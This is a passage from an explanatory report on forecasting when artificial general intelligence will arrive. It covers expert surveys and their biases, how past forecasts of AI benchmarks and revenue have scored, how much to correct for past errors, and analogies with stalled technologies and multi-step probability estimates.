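| 2050 | 40% | 2.6% |
| 2065 | 60% | 2.7% |
| 2100 | 80% | 2.0% |

The overall probability passes 50% in about 2057, not 2050.

LEAP's date of 2057 is ten years later than the 2047 date for HLMI in the 2023 survey. This seems odd because LEAP's definition leaves out physical work and allows a much higher cost, and its panelists answered after two and a half more years of rapid progress. Several differences could explain the gap. LEAP's panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as people who build AI. LEAP requires the system to be on sale and the panel to recognise it, which could happen well after a laboratory first builds it. HLMI respondents also had to assume that science would not be disrupted. The gap is therefore poor evidence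 that experts became more cautious.

### Three ways to use the answers

A forecaster can treat a survey as a starting distribution and update it as new evidence arrives. The rate in the first row of the table implies about a 16% chance that the LEAP panel will agree by the end of 2036 that AGI exists. Davidson's calendar-year rule gives 2.6% for AGI by the same date. Most of that difference probably reflects what the experts know about current AI systems, which Davidson deliberately left out of his rule.

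The starting distribution also has to reflect the time that has already passed. The 2023 curve for HLMI gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. If 2027 ends without HLMI, the chance by 2047 is

(50 − 10)/(100 − 10) ≈ 44%

Four years without success therefore lowers the forecast by only six percentage points, and news about AI progress during those years could easily outweigh that drop.

Surveys can also show how much experts disagree, but this is often not visible in the headline figures. LEAP's range from 2039 to 2065 describes a typical expert's uncertainty, and every expert could have given that same range. The averaged curves from AI Impacts combine individual uncertainty with disagreement between experts. If half of all researchers were certain of 2030 and the other half of 2100, the average would stay at 50% between those years, a view that nobody held. Grace and colleagues show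 a sample of individual curves, which vary enormously. The larger 2023 sample made the average more precise without bringing participants' opinions closer together.

Researchers seem to underestimate this spread. When AI Impacts asked 671 participants how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Some of the apparent disagreement comes from the survey itself, since the two forms of the question gave dates 17 years apart. By comparison, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others.

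These surveys are probably most reliable for tracking changes in opinion. If a question makes everyone's answers ten years too late, it does so every time, so the error cancels out when surveys are compared. LEAP also surveys the same people more than once. In mid-2025 and again in its eighth wave, it asked how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants moved by no more than one level, so opinion shifted only modestly.

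Forecasters can track a trend in expert opinion without assuming it will continue. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and at that pace it would have reached the present by 2025. A well-informed group's forecasts should not drift predictably in one direction, because anyone who expects to hold an earlier date next year has a reason to adopt it now. A long run of changes in the same direction suggests the group is reacting too slowly to the evidence.

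Opinions can also go out of date quickly. LEAP's eighth wave closed four months before OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations and six months before Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts for superhuman AI researchers to 2027. A forecaster who uses the panel's median of 2050 at the end of 2026 has to guess how the panel would have reacted to these events.

### Whether builders know the date

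People who build AI are best placed to judge what current systems can do, which methods are still improving and what the next models will look like. Those at leading companies also see models before the public does. Grace and colleagues think this familiarity is a good basis for educated guesses, but warn that AI researchers are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. The date of AGI also depends on things such as investment, chip supply and regulation, which a computer vision specialist may know little about.

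People closer to the leading AI companies tend to give earlier dates. In early 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* contrasts such forecasts with LEAP's. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers.

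One explanation for the early dates is that the staff already see effects of AI that will reach other people later. Among those who use AI at work, 59% of Anthropic staff and 26% of American adults reported a task that AI cut to a quarter of the time or less. But Anthropic's work includes a lot of programming, which is easier to automate than most work, so the staff may be generalising too much from their own jobs. Selection also contributes, because people who think that AGI is near have more reason to join a company that is trying to build it. They would probably have given early dates before they saw any unreleased model.

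Another reason to be suspicious of companies' forecasts is that promising AGI soon can attract investors and staff. This applies less to researchers in general. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, a position unlikely to promote their field. A motive to exaggerate also does not make a forecast wrong. Todd found that company leaders had recently been only slightly too optimistic, while AI experts had underestimated progress.

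A good recent record doesn't show that a forecaster's date for AGI is right. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, people who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted the next year's progress about as well as people who expected it later. The two groups agree about much of the near future and disagree about what happens after it, so a year of results does little to show which group is right.

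Surveys of researchers avoid relying on a few prominent people, but they have their own selection problem. Only 15% of those whom AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. A reader commenting on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, argued that researchers who were not worried about AI might have ignored the invitation and would have answered differently. A large sample does not solve this. If participants on average give high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047 and the other 85% would have said 40%, the average for everyone contacted is 41.5%.

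AI Impacts replies that it did a lot to prevent such a bias. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and it sent many reminders and offered payments, typically $50. About 95% of people who answered one question finished the survey, so few left after learning its topic. AI Impacts also argues that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a list of this size, citing an analysis that would predict about 10%. These points show that the survey was well run by the standards of its kind, but a typical response rate can still produce a biased sample.

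The differences that AI Impacts could measure were small. Women took part at 66% of the average rate, but they make up only about a tenth of the researchers. People with a first degree from Asia took part at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI 11 years sooner. Even if they were half of all researchers, restoring them to their full share would move an average date earlier by only

(50% − 42%) × 11 ≈ 0.9 years

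Unmeasured differences could be larger, because nobody knows what the 85% who didn't respond think about AI. The survey's wording changes the forecast far more than these corrections do, from 17 years to 34 when people are asked for probabilities instead of years. Only about 10% of participants said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the others probably had no settled date in mind and worked one out when asked. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, recommends treating the forecasts as "rough estimates".

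## How past forecasts of AI progress have scored

Comparing earlier forecasts with what happened is one way to find out how rough such estimates are. Until AGI arrives, this comparison can only show that a forecast of its date was too early. For example, a forecast of AGI by 2000 has failed, but nobody can yet show that a forecast of 2060 was too late. Forecasts of test scores or company revenue can already be shown to be too high or too low, so they provide most of the useful evidence.

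### Dates for AGI since 1950

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed a database of 257 predictions about AI, the oldest from the 1950s. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the middle of any range.

The predicted dates often differed by fifty years or more. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years away, compared with the 19 expected if predictions had been spread evenly over the following fifty years. One explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the predictor's work seem relevant but too distant to be proved wrong during their career. Armstrong and Sotala considered the clustering weak evidence of a preference for such dates. They found no support for another popular theory, that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12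 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

They also reported that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts and as 15 predictions that had already failed. Both comparisons turned out to have problems.

In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced the finding about experts to a misread spreadsheet. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a person was an expert, and Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used one labelled "expert authority", which recorded how the person had reached the prediction. A researcher who relied on intuition therefore counted as an expert, while one who offered a model counted as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and three others appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the predictor's field.

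| Predictor | Expected AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The groups do differ, but each contains few people, and the early dates from AGI researchers may again reflect who chooses to work on AGI. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, which removes duplicates and other unsuitable entries from the same data, also finds that people who volunteer a prediction in public tend to give dates about a decade earlier than similar people who answer a survey. A forecaster who collects dates from interviews and articles will therefore get an earlier average than the whole field would give.

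AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains that comparing failed predictions with the full set introduces a selection effect. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, the ten-year predictions from all three years have failed, along with the twenty-year predictions from 1980 and 1990 and the thirty-year predictions from 1980. Ten-year predictions make up half of the failures but only a third of all predictions. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter timelines than the full set. If the two look alike, recent forecasters must have behaved differently from earlier ones, so the similarity is poor evidence that they share the same faults.

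Directly comparing old and new predictions avoids this problem. AI Impacts found that people predicted similar waits before and after 2000, which suggests that new evidence had little influence on them. But a forecaster who believed in a constant hazard rate would also keep predicting the same wait.

The oldest predictions were more optimistic. All six from before 1980 were for waits shorter than the overall median of thirty years, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time. But the famous early optimists were probably not typical of their field. When Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the same era, their median answer was fifty years, though this figure is imprecise because the survey apparently offered no options between twenty and fifty years.

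### The 2022 tournament

Better evidence comes from forecasts made in a fixed format, with scoring rules agreed in advance. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats such as AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned to the AI results that occurred.

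| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

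Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. Over all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. This is partly because experts also expected faster progress in climate technology than superforecasters did, and there it made their forecasts worse. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, whereas the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The results therefore don't support a general rule that people underestimate new technologies.

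The institute also compared the participants with two simple formulas, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters beat neither. The median forecast was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend formula. Many of the questions concerned rare events that did not happen or measures that change slowly, which suits simple formulas, but the result still gives some reason to doubt intuitive adjustments to a trend line.

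In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks through the forecasting platform Hypermind. By the middle of 2022 the best MATH score was 50.3%, compared with a forecast of 12.7%. After this underestimate, Steinhardt and others made new forecasts for June 2023. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that MATH reached 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, while MMLU ended slightly above his median.

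The Metaculus crowd forecast was about as accurate as Steinhardt's or slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted much too low a score on MMLU. Steinhardt had publicly warned that this forecast looked too low, because combining two existing methods would probably already beat it. One large surprise therefore led some forecasters, but not all, to correct their expectations.

### Expectations for 2025

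Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of the year. The 421 participants were mostly early in their careers in AI, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results. Some participants answered before OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 and others answered after, so two of the tests have two starting scores.

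| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human expert = 1) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% (72% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
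| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, while some of the others were too high and some too low. The Cybench forecast was too low because some participants ignored the existing trend and others thought AI companies would avoid publishing scores that made their models look dangerous. On SWE-bench, many expected companies to train specifically for such a prominent test. Companies did, but scores still ended below the forecast.

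The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. Epoch AI attributes most of this to extraordinary growth, but a new calculation suggests that an outdated starting value mattered about as much. The $4.7 billion that participants saw included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The forecast implied growth of 16/4.7, or 3.4 times, and actual growth was 30.4/6.4, or about 4.8 times. The error therefore splits into two nearly equal parts:

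(6.4/4.7) × (4.8/3.4) ≈ 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 1.9

Had participants applied the same growth to the correct starting value, they would have forecast about $22 billion.

Their other forecasts about the wider world were mixed too. They overestimated public concern, and they gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI's models would reach the "high" level of chemical, biological and nuclear risk in the company's 2023 safety framework. The models did reach that level.

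Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. An average of 81% of these ranges contained the result for the five benchmarks, but only 58% did for revenue. As a group, participants were about as confident as they should have been about the benchmarks and much too confident about revenue.

### Forecasts for 2026

Todd scored forecasts over a later period, up to October 2026, and found larger errors. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so he could compare his own predictions with those of other members. The time horizons in the table are for an 80% success rate, not the usual 50%.

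| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, difficult programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
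| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were far too low, though he had been more optimistic than most of the panel. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, only a quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030.

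He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. He also didn't appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, because both roughly double the odds that a model solves a given problem.

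The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted much faster progress than these forecasts. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated the pace of actual progress as a percentage of the scenario's pace. In February 2026 they estimated it at about 65% for quantitative measures, and a preliminary update in July raised it to about 75%. They judged most of the scenario's qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

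The scenario's accuracy varied a lot between measures. It predicted a top score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months after companies in the scenario passed that mark. But its annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Todd notes that by September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the leading company.

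The overall figure also depends on how the grades are combined. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories raises the February result from about 65% to 75%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this method worse. The grade for time horizons depends on whether progress is compared with a published graph, which contained an error, or with the group's model. Progress was 66% as fast as the graph showed but 104% as fast as the model implied.

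In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, this transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the same arithmetic gives roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. These dates assume that the later, much stranger part of the scenario will slip by the same proportion as the part already graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to delay that later part further.

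AI progress can be slower than a scenario predicted and still faster than other forecasters predicted. This scenario's pace was very fast, and even three quarters of it exceeded what most people expected.

### Forecasts that were too fast or expected little change

Some well-known predictions about AI were much too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks twelve of the "loudest" public claims, five of which it had settled by August 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 was correct. The failures were Geoffrey Hinton's claim that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five hand-picked claims are not enough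 to estimate a general success rate, and in a simple count of hits and misses, a forecast that is off by a few months counts the same as one that is off by decades. Todd found that company leaders' six-month predictions would have been fairly accurate if read as six to 18 months.

Predictions of little change were often right. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and he reports that none had appeared. In early 2025 he wrote that "most of the economy will probably continue pretty much as normal". His forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

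AI Impacts' 2016 survey also did well. Its 352 participants gave dates for 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed their answers in 2023 and judged them "just right" overall, although ChatGPT had shocked many people. Most of the large errors in Todd's table come from later years, so researchers' expectations may have been reasonable until progress sped up.

### How much the errors prove

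Recent forecasts of AI capabilities have been too low far more often than too high. Many of these errors have the same cause, so their number alone doesn't show that the bias is very large.

The tournament results show how much this matters. The following calculation is new and treats the superforecasters' four probabilities as one person's. If the four AI results were independent, the chance of all four would be

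0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.003%

or about one in 32,000. But better language models raise scores on mathematics, exams and reading at the same time. If any advance large enough to win the gold medal would also have produced the other three results, the chance of all four would be 2.3%. That is still a bad miss, but it is a single one. Different studies also score the same events. Revenue appears in the AI Digest survey, in Todd's comparison and in the grading of *AI 2027*, so its rapid growth can look like three separate surprises.

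The forecasts also cover a short period, nearly all of them 2022 to 2026, when investment grew very quickly and progress on several measures sped up. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. They also note that models often approach the maximum score on leading benchmarks within two years of release. Organisers prefer questions about tests that current models fail, and developers then work on those tests, so scores on them may rise faster than AI's general usefulness.

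Even an excellent forecaster of test scores may have no special insight into AGI. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their views on long-term risks. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* notes that a naive reading of the AI Digest participants' success on benchmarks would suggest that AI is on course for their median HLMI date of 2030, but those who expected HLMI later had scored about as well.

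People with similar benchmark forecasts can disagree about AGI because they disagree about what the benchmarks measure. Epoch AI contrasts Eli Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is decades away. Someone with Erdil's view could predict every benchmark score correctly and still consider benchmarks a poor guide to human-level AI.

The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030 and will provide a more direct test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.

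### Why a correction can overshoot

A forecaster who has repeatedly predicted AI milestones too late will want to give earlier dates in future forecasts. This correction should usually be smaller than the past error, because part of that error was luck.

Suppose that a forecaster's last five milestones each arrived earlier than predicted, by 12 months on average. Let *b* be the typical size of the lasting bias that seemed plausible beforehand, *s* the typical effect of luck on one forecast, and *n* the number of independent forecasts. If both bias and luck follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the best correction is

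12 × *b*²/(*b*² + *s*²/*n*)

With *b* at 6 months, *s* at 12 months and five independent forecasts, the correction is 6.7 months. If all five errors came from the same event, *n* is 1 and the correction falls to 2.4 months. Moving every date forward by the full 12 months would overcorrect in both cases.

Epoch AI found that forecasts of the FrontierMath score in the AI Digest survey slightly overshot after OpenAI's o3 raised the record from 2% to about 25% within a month of the test's release. The median forecast was about 30% below the final result among participants who answered before o3, and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. Epoch AI's analyst had gone higher still, considering a score of 75% reasonable.

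Yet a forecast of FrontierMath scores made at the end of 2025 would have been more accurate if it had included o3's jump. Over the whole year, including that jump, a model's odds of solving a FrontierMath problem had grown about 34-fold. Extending that pace to September 2026 gives a score of about 90%. The odds had only doubled after o3, and extending that pace gives about 55%. The actual score was 94%. These projections are new calculations, and they show that a forecaster who overcorrected for a small error in 2025 could have made a large one in 2026.

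Correcting a forecast for past errors can also count the same surprise twice if the forecaster has already adjusted for it. Todd says he had fixed both of his mistakes by the end of 2025 and his forecasts improved afterwards, so adjusting his newer forecasts for the older errors would make the predicted progress too fast. The same applies to the LEAP panel, whose members updated their views of AI's long-term impact in the Forecasting Research Institute's eighth wave. A correction based on benchmarks would also have made the AI Digest survey's forecasts of public concern even less accurate.

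Lifland's forecasts show how often revisions can change direction. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since* lists his median forecast for AGI as 2032 when made in December 2024, 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 in November 2025. The later dates followed corrections to his group's model and evidence that AI tools could slow programmers down. A year later, METR's findings about Anthropic led the group to move its forecasts for superhuman AI researchers sharply earlier.

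It is also unclear how to correct an AGI date for past errors, because an error can be measured in years or as a ratio. In August 2025 Todd expected FrontierMath to be nearly solved in about five years, and it took about one, an error of four years or a factor of five. If the correction is applied at the end of 2026 to an AGI forecast of 2050, subtracting four years gives 2046, while dividing the remaining 24 years by five gives about 2031. Most of the scored forecasts looked less than four years ahead, so they offer little help in choosing between those dates.

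## How far evidence from narrow fields carries over to general AI

AGI has not been built yet, so every number in a forecast of its date comes from something else. Some numbers come from the history of other technologies, such as cars and superconductors, and some come from AI systems that do particular tasks, such as mathematics or programming. Each kind of evidence needs its own justification, because the history of lasers could be irrelevant to AI even if today's coding tests are an excellent guide to AGI.

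### From other hardware to AI

A plateau in another technology is relevant to AI only if the two fields are alike in ways that affect how long progress takes. The causes of past plateaus suggest comparing physical limits, the number of alternative routes to progress, growth in funding and effort, and dependence on a single measure. The record for superconducting temperature at ordinary pressure, which did not rise between 1993 and 2026, is a good test case.

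No known law of physics rules out artificial general intelligence (AGI) or a superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The evidence that AGI is possible is stronger, because the human brain already does what AGI is supposed to do, on about 20 watts, whereas nobody has ever seen such a superconductor. But the brain doesn't show that silicon chips can provide general intelligence for the price of a human worker.

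Physicists had several families of superconductors to explore, but for years they had no reliable way to tell which compounds were worth making. AI developers can improve a model by training it on more text, giving it more practice through reinforcement learning or letting it compute for longer before it answers. When one method stalls, another can make up for it. By one account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, but its models still improved. All three methods use the same chips and electricity, though, so a shortage of either would slow them all.

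The fields differ most in their inputs. Governments moved money away from superconductivity while the record was not improving. But the revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in 2026, according to Todd in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* That is a good reason to give AI a higher yearly chance of a breakthrough than a stalled field. It is also a reason to expect that chance to fall later, because growth has to slow well before three more years have passed. OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of about $100 billion a year by July 2026. Two more years of eightfold growth would bring that to $6.4 trillion, and a third to $51 trillion, more than a third of the world's annual output.

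Superconductivity looked stalled because people judged it by one number. AI has hundreds of tests, so a plateau on one can't hide progress on the rest. AGI, however, requires competence at nearly everything, so its date depends on whichever ability AI acquires last. Progress is already uneven across subjects. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits Epoch AI's capability index by subject. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If progress on a single necessary ability stalls as the superconducting record did, AGI won't arrive until that progress resumes.

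AI as a whole therefore doesn't look much like a stalled hardware field, and the 30% to 40% chance per decade that an established plateau ends is a poor estimate for AGI. That rate may still be a fair starting point for a single ability that has been slow to improve, such as handling unfamiliar objects.

### Laws of history

Some forecasters skip such comparisons and argue that technology as a whole follows a law. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that disputes about AI's future depend less on technical facts than on beliefs about how history works, and traces one such belief to the historian Henry Adams. In the 1900s, Adams applied the doubling rate of coal extraction to technology in general and then to human thought, and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

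Ray Kurzweil's version is more careful. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing exponentially and then levelling off. But another technology then takes over, and he argues that the whole series keeps growing exponentially. On this basis he expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

Kurzweil's account fits the argon flash and the laser, but it has the same weakness as Sahal's theory of guideposts. Kurzweil's defenders can explain any stalled record by saying that the next curve has not begun, so a forecaster cannot use the account to predict when progress will resume.

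Fisher and Severini separate people who consider an AI transformation inevitable from those who consider it likely. They put Nick Bostrom in the second group because his forecast depends on present trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. Their criticism is strong against claims of inevitability but weaker against someone who gives AGI a 30% chance by some date, since that person has already allowed for the possibility that progress might level off. It applies equally to sceptics who expect AI to level off because railways and rockets did.

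### Ten steps to under 1%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, took the opposite approach and split the arrival of AGI into ten events. They wrote for a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 between about 10% and 45%. They defined transformative AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in wide use. Each probability in the table assumes that the earlier events have happened.

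| Event by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% |
| AI can learn new skills faster than people do | 40% |
| AI costs under $25 for an hour's worth of human work | 16% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% |
| Regulation causes no long delay | 70% |
| AI itself prompts no long delay | 90% |
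| War causes no long delay | 70% |
| Pandemics cause no long delay | 90% |
| Economic depression causes no long delay | 95% |
| All ten | 0.4% |

"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" bases several of its estimates on past rates. It assumes that an economic depression happens once every 200 years, which is about a 10% chance in twenty years, and that a depression would have a 50% chance of delaying AGI past 2043. Multiplying the two gives about a 5% chance that a depression delays AGI past 2043.

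The lowest figure, for cost, relies on long-run hardware trends. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were 80% confident that AGI would need a computing speed within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. They estimated that computers were about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than brains and would gain at most about two within 15 years. That leaves a gap of three, so AGI would have to run on a thousandth of the brain's computation. On a bell curve with the spread they gave, one standard deviation is 4/1.28, or 3.1 orders of magnitude, and the chance of falling at least 3 below the centre is about 17%. This simplified reconstruction nearly matches their 16%. With a gap of two orders of magnitude, the chance would be 26%.

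The five technical events have a combined probability of 1.1%, and accounting for the five possible delays reduces it to 0.4%. A forecaster who assumes that wars and regulation will cause no delay would still get a very low probability.

### Steps that succeed together

Multiplying is correct only if each probability really takes the earlier successes into account. People find this hard, and the error can be enormous. Suppose that AGI needs five achievements and that each, considered alone, has a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is 3%. Now suppose the uncertainty is mostly about whether AI research is easy or hard. In an easy world, which has a 50% chance, each achievement is 90% likely, and in a hard world each is 10% likely. Each still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

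0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

The first success is strong evidence of an easy world, so the correct probabilities for the five steps are 50%, 82%, 89%, 90% and 90%. The technical probabilities in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders' list do not rise this way. An AI that could learn any skill faster than a person would also be very useful for designing robots and chips, yet the probabilities for those steps stay near 50%.

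The forecasters anticipated this objection and admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". They reply that they estimated each probability assuming the earlier steps had succeeded, and that they would otherwise have given substantially lower figures for cheap chips and the growth of chip factories. They add that success can make later steps harder, since a government that saw a rival building AGI might regulate or go to war. This is a fair answer for delays such as regulation and war, but it is less convincing for the technical steps, because they expected AI to give little help in improving hardware.

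The definition of AGI affects the estimate as much as the arithmetic does. AGI in the usual sense needs neither robots nor a vast expansion of chip factories, so only the first three events are necessary. The product of their probabilities is 3.8%, almost ten times the published figure.

The premise about cost has held up worst. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that Anthropic's newest model took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task in one set of tests. That is the price of 64 minutes of human work at $25 an hour. AI is therefore already within the limit that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16% chance of being met by 2043, on any task that the model completes properly and that would take a person more than 64 minutes. However, they were estimating the price of a system that could do everything, and nobody can yet say what that would cost.

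"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" also argues that AI is unlikely to learn quickly, because people acquire many skills through years of feedback on one attempt after another. Reinforcement learning now lets a model make huge numbers of attempts in parallel, which works very well where a computer can check the answer and less well elsewhere. Cheap, capable robots still don't exist, so the paper's doubts about robots still hold. None of the disasters it considers has stopped AI development so far, but 2043 is still 16 years away.

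### Hanson's question to experts

The second inference is from particular AI abilities to general ability. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson began asking AI researchers he met what share of the distance to human-level ability their own subfield had covered in the past twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up. A typical answer was 5% to 10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At those rates, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years.

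The method's strengths are that experts report what they have seen instead of what they expect, and that they discuss only the subject they know best. It also includes the slow subfields that rarely make the news. The sample was small and informal, but researchers from different subfields gave similar answers.

Yet several subfields covered most of the remaining distance in under fifteen years. Mathematics is the clearest case after the proofs of 2026. The old rate was too low partly because it came from a period with far less computing power and money. If a subfield had covered 5% of the distance by 2012 and its total progress then doubled every five years, it would reach human level after 22 years, in 2034. Hanson had asked the experts about acceleration, but they had none to report yet.

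Limiting experts to their own subfields also left out the possibility that one method could advance several subfields at once. Training large models on text improved translation, programming and the answering of exam questions together. A translation specialist in 2012 could not have predicted this from the history of translation.

Specialists still misjudge how soon AI will reach milestones of this kind. In late 2025 the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030, but a new OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that there were only 15 problems and that earlier models had together already solved three, so the new model's five were a smaller advance than the percentages make it seem.

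Hanson's estimate of centuries could still be right for AGI, because AGI requires progress in the slowest subfields as well as the fast ones. If one necessary ability advances only 10% of the way to human level every twenty years, successes in other subfields will bring AGI sooner only if they also speed up progress on that ability. The main dispute is whether they do.

### Test scores and real work in late 2026

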